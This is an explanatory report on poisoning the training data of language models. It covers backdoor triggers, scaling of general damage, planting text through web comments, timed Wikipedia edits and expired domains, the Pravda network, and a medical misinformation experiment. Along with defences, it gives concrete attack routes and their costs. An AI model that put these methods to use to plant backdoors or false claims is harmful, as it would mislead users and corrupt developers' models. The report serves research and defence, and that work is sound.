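Each row comes from a single training run, so the first figure differs from the three-run average of 10.5%. The slight rise in the last row is probably noise. The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that were enough to produce gibberish reliably, but the backdoor for this behaviour almost never worked, even with 32 attempts.

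The attack's success also depended on how the documents were written. With the file-path trigger, the same share of poisoned data gave 92.7% success in one style of document and 3.2% in another. An attacker who chose the wrong style could plant hundreds of thousands of documents and achieve little. Hu and colleagues trained all three models on the same amount of text, so their experiment doesn't show whether the number of documents needed to plant such a behaviour would stay constant in larger datasets.

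It is also unknown whether 250 documents would be enough for the largest models. The largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complicated behaviour such as stealing data. Anthropic also says it is unclear whether the pattern continues in larger models, or for behaviours such as writing insecure code.

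All these experiments also start with the poisoned documents already in the training set. If each planted document had a one in a hundred chance of being included, a real attacker would have to plant 25,000 to get 250 in. Anthropic considers access to the training data a greater obstacle than the number of documents. It points out that an attacker who was certain of getting one page into the training set could make that page longer.

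One person could produce 250 documents without a botnet. Automated accounts would help if most of the documents never reached the training data, or if websites limited how much each account could post. The documents in the gibberish experiment were long, at about 1,680 tokens each, so 250 ordinary comments might not have the same effect.

### Damage to the whole model

Poison Fountain's members want models to get worse in general, and for this goal the share of poisoned data does matter. To measure how much, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data with different shares of poison and compared each one with a model trained for just as long on clean data. Much as in the 250-document study, the poison was a trigger followed by gibberish or by a switch of language, in this case to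 French. But Halder and colleagues tested the models on ordinary text without the trigger and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts the text less well.

If *ε* is the poisoned share and *Δ* is the relative increase in perplexity compared with the clean model, the results roughly follow a power law,

*Δ* ≈ *C* × *ε*^*a*.

The constant *C* sets the overall level of damage, and the exponent *a* determines how fast the damage falls as the share shrinks:

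| Exponent *a* | Effect of cutting the poisoned share to a tenth |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | damage falls to about a third |
| 1 | damage falls to a tenth |
| 1.5 | damage falls to about a thirtieth |
| 2 | damage falls to a hundredth |

Halder and colleagues found that the exponent varied with model size and stage of training. Early in training it was close to 1. Later it fell towards 0 in the smaller models, where the amount of poison made less and less difference to the damage, and rose above 1 in the larger ones. At the end of the planned training, both *a* and *C* were higher for larger models. If the law holds over a wide enough range, heavy poisoning therefore damages a larger model more than a small one, but very light poisoning damages it less.

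These exponents are surprising because the simplest theory predicts exactly 2. Suppose a model has a single parameter *θ*. Its loss, or error, is *θ*²/2 on honest data and (*θ* − 1)²/2 on poisoned data, so honest data pulls *θ* towards 0 and poison pulls it towards 1. Training on a mixture minimises

(1 − *ε*) × *θ*²/2 + *ε* × (*θ* − 1)²/2,

and the minimum is at *θ* = *ε*. The loss on honest data has then risen from 0 to *ε*²/2. With 1% poison the increase is 0.00005, and with 10% it is 0.005, a hundred times as much. The parameter moves in proportion to the poison, but the loss curve is flat at its lowest point, so a small move away from it does very little harm.

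Halder and colleagues proved that the same holds for any number of parameters if the loss varies smoothly and training on clean data has reached a true minimum. The damage can then grow only as a whole-number power of the share, normally the square, so a fractional exponent means that at least one condition fails.

The second condition often fails, because developers stop training before the model reaches a minimum. The model is then still on a slope, so a small push changes the loss in proportion to its size. This explains an exponent of 1 but not a fractional exponent. To explain fractional exponents, Halder and colleagues point to the many directions in which a language model's parameters can change with almost no effect on the loss. Training moves the parameters slowly in these directions, and poisoned data can push them a long way.

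In their account, the part of the honest data's lesson that the model has yet to learn shrinks with training time *T* as *T*^(−*β*), while the influence of the poison grows as *T*^*γ*. The damage then contains one term proportional to *ε* × *T*^(*γ* − *β*) and another proportional to *ε*² × *T*^(2*γ*). The two are about equal when *T* is near *ε*^(−1/(*β* + *γ*)). At that point both are proportional to *ε*^*a*, with

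*a* = 2*β* / (*β* + *γ*).

If *β* is three times *γ*, for example, the exponent is 1.5. Halder and colleagues rigorously derived fractional exponents only for a much simpler statistical model. For language models, they have to assume that the nearly flat directions follow a certain pattern, which their measurements on one model support. They also have to assume that their training runs lasted about as long as the formula requires.

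The measured law relating general damage to the poisoned share matters more to an attacker than its explanation. In the 250-document study, the poisoned share was 22 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest, and the backdoor worked in both. General damage would fall by the same factor of 22 if the law's exponent were 1, and by a factor of about 100 if it were 1.5. These figures are only illustrations, because Halder and colleagues used much larger shares of poison and warn that the law may change at very small ones. But tests by Souly and colleagues also suggest that enough poison to plant a backdoor can do almost no general damage. A Pythia model they poisoned to switch languages scored within one percentage point of the original on eight standard tests.

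Poison Fountain would need about ten times as many poisoned pages to do the same general damage to a model trained on ten times as much text.

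## Getting text into training data through comments, Wikipedia edits and expired domains

The experiments with hidden triggers skipped the step of getting planted text into the training set. Graf and colleagues estimated how often this step would succeed if an attacker posted the text in comments on other people's websites, a method that suits a botnet. They assumed a single operator who posts comments with automated software. The operator has ordinary access to the web but no access to the developer's data, and doesn't know which pages a crawler will visit.

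### The inclusion probability of a comment

Graf and colleagues split the inclusion probability into three parts:

*P*(inclusion) = *P*(the page takes comments) × *P*(the comment survives text extraction) × *P*(the page passes the filters).

Of 181,857 pages scanned from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl, 3.4% contained code from known comment systems.

The second part depends on the software that developers use to turn a saved web page into plain text. This software removes menus and other clutter, and sometimes the comments too. Graf and colleagues replaced the comments on saved pages with their own and ran the extraction program that the makers of Dolma 3 use. The extracted text included their comments 71.9% of the time.

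The third part uses Dolma 3's filters, which judge whole pages. Simple rules on things such as length and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages. A filter for English kept 40.4% of those, and a program that scores text quality kept 47.1% of the pages that passed both. That leaves 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471, or 5.5%, of the original pages.

The inclusion probability is therefore 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.) An operator who wanted 250 pages in the training set, the number that was enough for the gibberish backdoor, would have to try 250 / 0.0013, or about 190,000 pages chosen at random.

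That number overstates the difficulty, because nearly all of those pages have no comment section and the software can skip them. On a page that takes comments, the chance of inclusion is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, so the operator would have to post only about 6,300 comments. Much of the loss comes from pages in other languages, so posting only on English pages would reduce the number to roughly 2,600.

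Because the filters evaluate whole pages, the wording of a comment makes little difference. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones. Graf and colleagues also had a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds, using feedback on which ones had survived, but the survival rate did not rise significantly.

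They also checked whether an attacker could buy advertisements instead, which would require no fake accounts. They found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots on pages in Common Crawl. Most advertisements load only after a browser has opened the page, and Common Crawl saves the page before that happens. Even when the researchers opened 10,000 pages in a real browser, they found no advertiser's text that the extraction software could have read.

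### Short comments and long documents

The figure of 6,300 comments is based on counting each comment as equivalent to one of the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment. But Graf and colleagues' comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens. So 250 comments contain about 12,500 tokens, or 3% as much text as the 250 documents.

| What the comments have to match | Comments in the training set | Comments posted | Random pages tried |
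|---|---|---|---|
| The number of documents | 250 | about 6,300 | about 190,000 |
| The amount of text | 8,400 | about 210,000 | about 6.2 million |

It isn't clear which row is closer to the truth. If a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn a backdoor, as Souly and colleagues suspect, the number of documents matters more than their length. But each of their documents had at least 400 tokens of gibberish after the trigger, which wouldn't fit in a 50-token comment. For this backdoor, the answer is probably between the two rows.

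Some developers also have a language model rephrase web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this on about 300 pages for each of several kinds of poison. Gibberish survived on 1.2% of the pages, whereas claims that one company was better than another survived on 65.3%. If a developer rephrased every page, an operator would have to post more than 500,000 gibberish comments to get 250 through, but only about 9,700 comments with such claims. Comments are therefore a much better way to spread a claim than to plant the gibberish backdoor from the 250-document study.

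Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents would be more than all of Wikipedia, which supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. But to reach that share, an operator would have to try to plant a comment on every page in Common Crawl. The comparison also counts a page with one planted comment the same as a whole Wikipedia article.

### What could make the estimate wrong

Graf and colleagues posted only on their own test copies of WordPress, the software behind most of the comment sections they found, because posting on real websites could have harmed the sites and their users. The 3.4% therefore counts pages with a comment system, including those where a spam filter or a moderator would stop an automated comment. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, only 84,429, or 23%, let people post without an account. The comment also has to stay up until a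 crawler next visits the page. If only one comment in ten lasted that long, the operator would have to post 63,000 comments instead of 6,300.

Repeating the same text could lower the odds further. Graf and colleagues found that removing duplicate documents eliminated none of their pages, which is unsurprising, since each planted comment sits on a different page. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the language models trained on Dolma 3, describes a more thorough process that removes identical documents, then nearly identical ones, and finally passages that recur across the dataset. A botnet that posted the same paragraph on thousands of pages could lose most of its copies in the last step.

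Filters also differ widely between developers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected text from Poison Fountain and ran it through copies of the filters for three open training sets. The filters for DCLM let through 0.1% of it, those for FineWeb 13.0%, and those for C4 50.8%. To get 250 of these texts into the training set, an attacker would need crawlers to capture about 250,000 pages for DCLM and about 500 for C4. The percentages are for whole pages, so they do not apply directly to comments, but they show that one set of filters is a poor guide to another, and the leading companies keep their filters secret.

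None of the filters removed Poison Fountain's text for being false. Most of the rejected texts broke a rule that most words must contain a letter, and real technical documentation breaks that rule even more often. The filters used for StarCoder2, a family of open models that write code, passed 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code, although the researchers found errors in two thirds of the Poison Fountain samples they checked by hand.

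Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also looked for planted text that had reached real datasets. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 different documents from three addresses that serve such text. Only 14 of them came from Poison Fountain's own feed. The rest came from two "tarpits", which are websites that trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. (Common Crawl also contains pages from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, according to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026).)

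One of the tarpits, Nepenthes, had been running long enough for its pages to appear in FineWeb. Two of the crawls used to build FineWeb had captured 36 of its pages. The researchers searched the FineWeb documents from those crawls and found one of the 36, a page of nonsense about the Red Sox, the Dutch and the population of Las Vegas. That is a survival rate of about 3%, which is what the researchers had predicted using their copy of the FineWeb filters and is close to the 4% that Graf and colleagues calculated for comments. One page is too few for a precise estimate, but it did reach a published training set from a website.

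### The effect on a model

Graf and colleagues tested how planted comments affect a model by training models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with comments that favoured one company over a competitor. The three pairs were Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short texts in which someone asks a question, such as which brand is more comfortable, and gets an answer that favours the promoted company. They used 40 for training and kept 20 for testing.

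In the test, the researchers compared the probability a model gave to an answer favouring the promoted company with the probability it gave to the same answer with the two names swapped. The model's score is the percentage of cases in which the answer favouring the promoted company was more likely, so an unbiased model should score about 50%. The largest model scored 52.5% without poison and 71.5% when poison made up 0.1% of its training tokens.

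The table gives the rise in points over a clean model of the same size. The first number in each cell is the rise after pretraining, and the second is what remained after instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions.

| Parameters | 0.001% of tokens | 0.01% of tokens | 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 → 1.8 | 9.5 → 5.5 | 18.6 → 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 → 3.1 | 16.0 → 5.3 | 20.1 → 5.6 |
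| 260 million | 6.5 → 4.2 | 15.1 → 2.9 | 19.6 → 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 → 1.5 | 17.6 → 2.7 | 20.7 → 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 → 2.3 | 18.7 → 3.3 | 19.0 → 2.6 |

After pretraining, the effect levelled off at about 20 points. In the largest model, a tenth of the highest dose produced almost the full effect, and a hundredth produced more than half of it.

Even these small shares represent a lot of comments. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so 0.001% was 520,000 tokens, or about 10,400 comments of average length. If each comment had a 4% chance of inclusion, an operator would have to post about 260,000 comments to get that many in, and 26 million to reach the highest dose.

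For models that train on trillions of tokens, the size of the attack depends heavily on whether the share of poisoned text or the number of poisoned comments determines the effect. If it is the share, poisoning 0.001% of a one-trillion-token training set takes about 200,000 comments, and an operator would have to post about five million for that many to be included. If it is the number, posting 260,000 might still be enough.

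Graf and colleagues did not test this directly, but their results allow a rough comparison because the larger models trained on more text. The 65-million-parameter model with 0.01% poison and the 709-million-parameter model with 0.001% were both trained on poison equivalent to between 5,000 and 6,000 comments. Their scores rose by 9.5 and 11.1 points, although the second model's share of poison was ten times smaller. At ten times these doses, the scores rose by 18.6 and 17.6 points. Another pair of models fits less well, since about 12,000 comments raised the 150-million-parameter model's score by 16.0 points, while about 10,400 raised the 1.3-billion-parameter model's score by only 11.2.

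Before instruction tuning, the number of comments seems to predict the effect better than their share of the training data does, as in the 250-document study. This is more surprising for a targeted change than for a backdoor, because there is plenty of genuine text about Citroën to dilute the comments. Perhaps little of that text addresses whether Citroën is better than Renault. Larger models may also learn more from each comment, which would hide the effect of dilution.

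The experiment probably makes comments look more effective than they would be in practice. The researchers put the poison directly into the training data, so it did not have to pass any filters. They also had only 40 texts for each pair of companies, so even at the lowest dose they must have repeated each text about 260 times in the largest model's training data. A filter for repeated passages might have removed most of those copies.

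### Whether the preference lasts

The planted preference nearly disappeared after instruction tuning, which the models most people use have gone through. In the largest model, the 19-point rise shrank to 2.6 points. With only 20 test texts for each pair of companies, a difference that small could be chance. Larger doses of poison did not make the preference last. The three doses left rises of 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points, although the largest dose was a hundred times the smallest.

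Comments that looked like ordinary writing were even less effective. In the main experiment, the planted texts were transcripts labeled "User" and "Assistant", which few real comments would have. When Graf and colleagues left out the labels, the highest dose still raised the largest model's score by 18.2 points after pretraining, but after instruction tuning the model scored 0.3 points lower than a clean one.

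The instruction tuning used general examples of chat and safe behaviour and contained no planted text, so a developer may remove most of a planted preference without knowing it was there. The remaining effect also tended to be smaller in larger models, which suggests that a leading chatbot would be harder to influence this way. A product built on a model that has had only pretraining would still have the full bias.

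An earlier experiment gave a different result. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. In one version, 0.1% of the data was planted text that favoured one side in each of 100 comparisons. Half compared products, such as HP and Epson printers, and half concerned facts. For example, the planted text falsely claimed that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. After fine-tuning and preference tuning on clean data, the models still leaned towards the planted answers in both groups.

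The poison in that experiment was not much more concentrated. Dividing 0.1% of the data evenly among 100 comparisons gives 0.001% for each, which is Graf and colleagues' lowest dose, or about a million tokens. The results may differ because the two teams fine-tuned their models on different examples, but neither team tested that explanation. Zhang, Rando and colleagues covered far more comparisons, while Graf and colleagues used newer fine-tuning data, which is probably closer to what developers use today. An operator could not know which result to expect until the developer released the model.

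### Wikipedia edits before a snapshot

An attacker might also have more effect with fewer contributions by targeting a source that developers value highly, such as Wikipedia. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but its editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a false statement is unlikely to still be there when a crawler arrives.

Developers usually download a snapshot of Wikipedia rather than crawl the site. The Wikimedia Foundation publishes these copies of all the articles at regular intervals. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) found that an outsider could predict when a given article would be copied, usually to within about half an hour. A false edit made just before then would stay in the snapshot even if an editor soon removed it from the live article.

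Such an edit fails if the process has already copied the article, and if it comes too early, an editor may undo it before the article is copied. Carlini and colleagues studied 18 months of past edits to see how quickly editors had reacted, and worked out the timing that best balanced the two risks. Without making any edits themselves, they estimated that at least 6.5% of false edits would end up in the English snapshot.

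In 35 other languages, the estimate ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, so the copying is easier to predict. Models for these languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia, because there is less other text to train on.

The 6.5% success rate for an edit, before the developer's filters, is not much better than the 4% for a comment, though an edit can be much longer than a typical comment. Getting 250 edits into one English snapshot would take about 3,800 attempts within roughly a day. Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks vandals' addresses. Carlini and colleagues' estimate ignores both measures, so they considered poisoning on the scale of their highest figures unlikely. The method needs few accounts only if the target is narrow, such as a subject that a handful of articles cover.

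The effect of a Wikipedia edit depends on how much weight developers give Wikipedia in their training data. In 2024, Zhang, Rando and colleagues noted that Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the training data for the open model OLMo. An attacker who could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia would alter nearly 0.3% of that data, well above the 0.1% in their experiments. Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, so the same calculation gives about 0.004%.

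Carlini and colleagues suggested two remedies to the Wikimedia Foundation. The first was to copy the articles in random order over a full day, which they estimated would protect about 90% of them from a badly timed or randomly timed edit. The second was to hold each snapshot back and apply the corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. Waiting one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%.

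The Wikimedia Foundation has since changed its snapshots, though apparently for other reasons. It decided to publish them once a month instead of twice, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in its public task tracker. This halves the number of opportunities for a timed edit. The foundation also introduced a new set of files, which its *Wikimedia Downloads* page now recommends over the old ones. The task entry gives stability as the advantage of the new files and does not mention random order or a waiting period.

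### Expired domains

Carlini and colleagues also described an attack that needs no accounts and little money. It works on image datasets, which are often too large or too legally risky to publish in full. Their makers instead publish a list of web addresses with a caption for each image, and anyone who wants to train a model downloads the images from those addresses. Some of the websites have since closed. An attacker who buys a closed site's domain name can put different images at the old addresses, and everyone who downloads the dataset after that will get those instead.

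At 2023 prices, $60 a year was enough to control 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two lists of several hundred million images. For LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images, at roughly a seventh of a cent each. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their websites had closed:

| Dataset | Year of release | Images on expired domains | Share that $1,000 could buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
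| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 1.19% | at least 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |

Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on the day it was released and found that an attacker could already control 0.1% of its images by buying $1,000 worth of expired domains. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the image addresses, and some of the domains had expired in that time.

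Replacing a small share of a dataset's images was enough to change how a model behaved. The researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in a private copy of LAION-400M, then trained a model on it to match images with captions. They had no control over the captions, so they replaced images whose existing captions suited their purpose. The model misidentified a particular picture as they intended in 60% of their attempts. A similar attack, meant to make a safety filter classify a harmless picture as obscene, worked more than 90% of the time.

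Carlini and colleagues bought several expired domains and recorded the requests to find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but they served no images. They also looked for signs of earlier attacks of this kind but found none. The most suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

Six of the datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual 12M, have since followed the researchers' recommendation to list a cryptographic hash for each image. A hash is a short code computed from the file, and it changes if the file changes at all. Downloaders can recompute the code and discard any image that does not match. This stops the attack completely, but only for people who switch on the check, and it also discards images that a website has merely resized or compressed. In one dataset from 2018,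 2.9 million of the original 3.3 million images were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes.

Language models trained on Common Crawl do not have this weakness, because Common Crawl stores the text of each page when it visits. But storing the text also helps the operator of a comment botnet, because a planted comment stays in the archive even if the website's owner deletes it after the crawler has saved the page. Developers who use that crawl years later can still train on the comment.

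## False claims published in bulk: the Pravda network and a medical experiment

An operator who owns the websites doesn't have to get past anyone else's spam filters or moderators. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a large group of automated news sites that republish pro-Russian material for readers in dozens of countries. Several research groups believe the sites are really meant to influence AI models.

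### The network and its output

VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, identified at least 193 sites in the network in *Portal Kombat* (2024). The oldest dated from 2013 and carried local news for Russian and Ukrainian towns. In June 2023 the operators launched five sites for Western countries, with "pravda" (Russian for "truth") in their names. These five published 152,464 articles in less than three months, or about 340 per site per day.

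The sites copied all of this from Telegram posts, Russian news agency reports and official announcements. They seem to have put some of it through translation software, which turned the French foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, into "the Column". Very few people read the articles. In November 2023 the five sites averaged 31,000 visits each, or about three visits per article if they were still publishing at the same rate.

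The network has since grown. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted 3.6 million articles in 2024 and 6.3 million in 2025, when nearly 300 sites were active. DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025), an investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and the Finnish company CheckFirst, linked the sites to TigerWeb, an IT company in occupied Crimea.

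The claim that the network targets AI became widely known in early 2025. The American Sunlight Project, a research group in Washington, warned that the network's articles were probably flooding the training data of language models, a tactic it called "LLM grooming". Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) wrote in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, an audit for NewsGuard, that the network was doing this deliberately. They quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who had told Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

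Dougan's remark shows that the idea was circulating in Moscow, but not that the network's operators had adopted it. DFRLab considers it almost certain that they meant the articles for machines, and notes that the sites give crawlers a full directory of their pages. But such directories also help ordinary search engines, and VIGINUM's report described the sites as an attempt to reach people through search, without mentioning AI. The lack of readers is consistent with either explanation, since an attempt to attract people could have failed.

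### Two audits that disagree

Sadeghi and Blachez reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims 33% of the time. Seven months later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported a rate of 5% in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. The researchers had collected the chatbots' answers in April, when they had had little time to improve.

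According to the technology news site The Decoder, NewsGuard tested the chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. The chatbots repeated the story in 33.5% of answers, debunked it in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in 18.2%. NewsGuard normally asks about each claim in three ways: a neutral question, a question that assumes the claim is true, and a request from somebody who wants to spread it. Giving ten chatbots three prompts per story would produce 450 answers, which fits those percentages.

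Alyukov and colleagues asked four chatbots 13 yes-or-no questions, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, and requested an explanation and a list of sources. They adapted five questions from NewsGuard, wrote three about well-known claims, and based five on obscure details they had found only in the network's stories.

| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
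| Subjects | 15 false stories | 13 questions |
| Wording | neutral, leading and malicious | neutral |
| Answers | probably 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated the false claim | 33.5% | 5% (21 answers) |
| Answers that linked to the network | not part of the 33.5% figure | 8% (34 answers) |

The wording could account for much of the gap. If a third of NewsGuard's prompts came from an imaginary propagandist, a chatbot that obeyed them was following instructions, which is weak evidence of what it had learned. Leading questions also encourage agreement. The choice of stories matters less. Even if all 21 false answers in the Harvard study had come from the five questions adapted from NewsGuard, the rate for those questions would have been only 13%.

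Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts or scoring rules, and for including in its count some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. The second criticism is hard to assess because NewsGuard had a separate category for answers that debunked a claim, and put almost half of the answers in it. The 416 answers in Alyukov and colleagues' own study contain little more information than 52 would, one per chatbot for each question, because three of the four chatbots gave a different verdict only 3% to 4% of the time when asked the same question again.

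Neither audit included a control group of false claims that the network had not published, so a high rate could simply mean that chatbots are bad at recognising recent falsehoods. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) suggests that this is part of the explanation. In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated false claims about the news in general more than 28% of the time, not far below the 33% for the Pravda network's claims a year earlier.

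### Gaps in reliable coverage

Alyukov and colleagues blame *data voids*, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. The 96 answers to their three questions about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, contained no links to the network. All 34 links appeared in answers to narrower questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

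They treat this as evidence against grooming, because successful grooming should produce links on every kind of question. That test seems too strict. Publishing pages in bulk should work best where there is the least competition, just as a dozen false ratings can change the score of an obscure film but not a popular one. The chatbot found nothing better because of the lack of competing pages, and it found that particular claim because the network had published it. VIGINUM had seen the same pattern in Google results before concern turned to chatbots. The French site did not appear among the first results for "France Ukraine", but it ranked first for unusual combinations of words.

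The evidence counts against the idea that the network targets gaps. It copies whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish, whereas an operator trying to fill gaps would concentrate on obscure subjects. Its volume may still fill some gaps by chance, because a network that publishes millions of articles is likely to have one on almost any obscure claim that Russian sources have made. A few pages could be enough to fill a single gap.

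Most of the chatbots that linked to the network warned the user in some way. Only four of the 34 answers used its pages to support a false claim. About a third of the rest presented those pages as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

Other Russian sources may matter more than the Pravda network. For the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's investigation *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in five languages. Of 300 answers, 18% cited sources attributed to the Russian state, but only two links led to the Pravda network. Wording again made a large difference, as the chatbots cited state-attributed sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions and 24% of answers to questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view.

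Counting links to known sites can also miss a lot of propaganda. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders read 2,183 search results in nine languages. A blocklist of propaganda sites missed most of the pages that supported Russian narratives, because many of those pages were on mainstream sites.

### Audits from 2026

More recent audits also disagree. Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026), in *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem*, tested the free version of Anthropic's Claude for NewsGuard in late April, using ten pro-Kremlin claims that had appeared since January. Claude repeated a false claim in three of 20 answers to neutral and leading prompts, and in two of ten answers to malicious ones. It cited three Pravda sites and the state broadcaster RT in support. In one answer it confirmed a false claim that 450 Ukrainians drown or otherwise die each month while crossing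 a river to avoid the draft, a figure that propagandists had falsely attributed to Human Rights Watch.

NewsGuard presents this as a sharp decline because Claude had cited Russian state-affiliated sources only 4% of the time in seven earlier audits. But with a sample of only 20, three citations are compatible with a true rate anywhere between 3% and 38% (the 95% confidence interval).

In August, NPR and NewsGuard asked popular chatbots and search engines 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had begun spreading since December 2025. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) concluded that the chatbots did "surprisingly well". The Policy Genome asked six chatbots seven questions about Russian narratives and found that the risk of a false answer depended on the language of the question (Euronews, 2026). These audits asked too few questions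 to show whether chatbots as a whole are becoming easier or harder to mislead.

### Separating training from retrieval

None of these audits can show that the network changed a model, because the researchers tested finished chatbots, most of which could search the web. A link to a Pravda site shows that the chatbot retrieved the page, but the model might have repeated the claim without it. A false answer with no such link could come from training, from a page the chatbot read but did not cite, or from hallucination.

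In the Harvard study, for example, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers but never linked to the network, whereas Copilot supplied 28 of the 34 links to it and seldom confirmed a false claim. NewsGuard's 33% has a separate problem, because it combines results from chatbots that worked in different ways. Claude, one of the ten, gained web search only in the month NewsGuard published the audit.

The dates of the claims sometimes show whether a model retrieved them or learned them in training. The stories that Claude repeated in April 2026 were at most four months old, and it cited pages that contained them, so retrieval is by far the most likely explanation. Retrieval alone can also change an answer. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, gave models articles from one country's state media along with questions about disputed territory, and the answers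 shifted towards that country's claims.

DFRLab looked for an effect on training by searching Common Crawl. The archive held 37 articles from the network's English site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. If these passed the filters for Dolma 3 about as often as other English pages, about 5,000 would remain. DFRLab predicts that this much material will "almost certainly" skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. It could not test this because the training data for Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open model suitable for its method, ends in December 2023, before the network had published most of its articles.

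DFRLab instead tested older propaganda by giving the model the opening of an article and checking whether it could supply the rest. The model completed an RT article about American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the model reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site from another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta may have filtered those pages out, but models also rarely memorise a page that appears only once or twice in their training data. The test also doesn't show whether the model would present the RT article's claims as true if a user asked about them.

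The strongest evidence that propaganda changes models through training concerns China. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training set, matched material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. They then further trained Llama 2 13B, an older open model, on such material. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's answers, where 50% would mean no change.

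That experiment used about as many documents as there might be Pravda pages left in Common Crawl, but the comparison overstates the network's likely influence. Waight and colleagues added their documents after the model's original training, so no later text could weaken the effect, whereas a developer would scatter the Pravda pages among billions of others. Commercial chatbots also gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Influence through training would produce this pattern, but text in the two languages also differs in many other ways.

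Some developers now remove the network's pages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the report on a multilingual language model, describes a filter that excludes websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. This filter cannot stop the same claims from entering through Telegram posts or mainstream sites that repeat them. In *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), DFRLab also found Wikipedia articles that cited the network.

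### False medical articles for five dollars

A controlled experiment can answer the question the audits leave open, because the researchers decide what the model trains on. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on The Pile, a widely used open collection of training text. They replaced a small part of the training data with false medical articles written by a language model, then compared the resulting models with models trained on the unaltered data.

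The smallest attack replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with misinformation about vaccines. Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%. The million tokens came from 2,000 articles that cost $5 in total to generate, according to a passage from the study quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*.

The rise was modest, perhaps because so much honest text about vaccines exists. The same share of poison had raised the bias of Graf and colleagues' largest model by 11.2 points before instruction tuning. The two numbers measure different things and are only loosely comparable, but what a model says about vaccine safety is probably harder to change by poisoning than how it compares two car makers.

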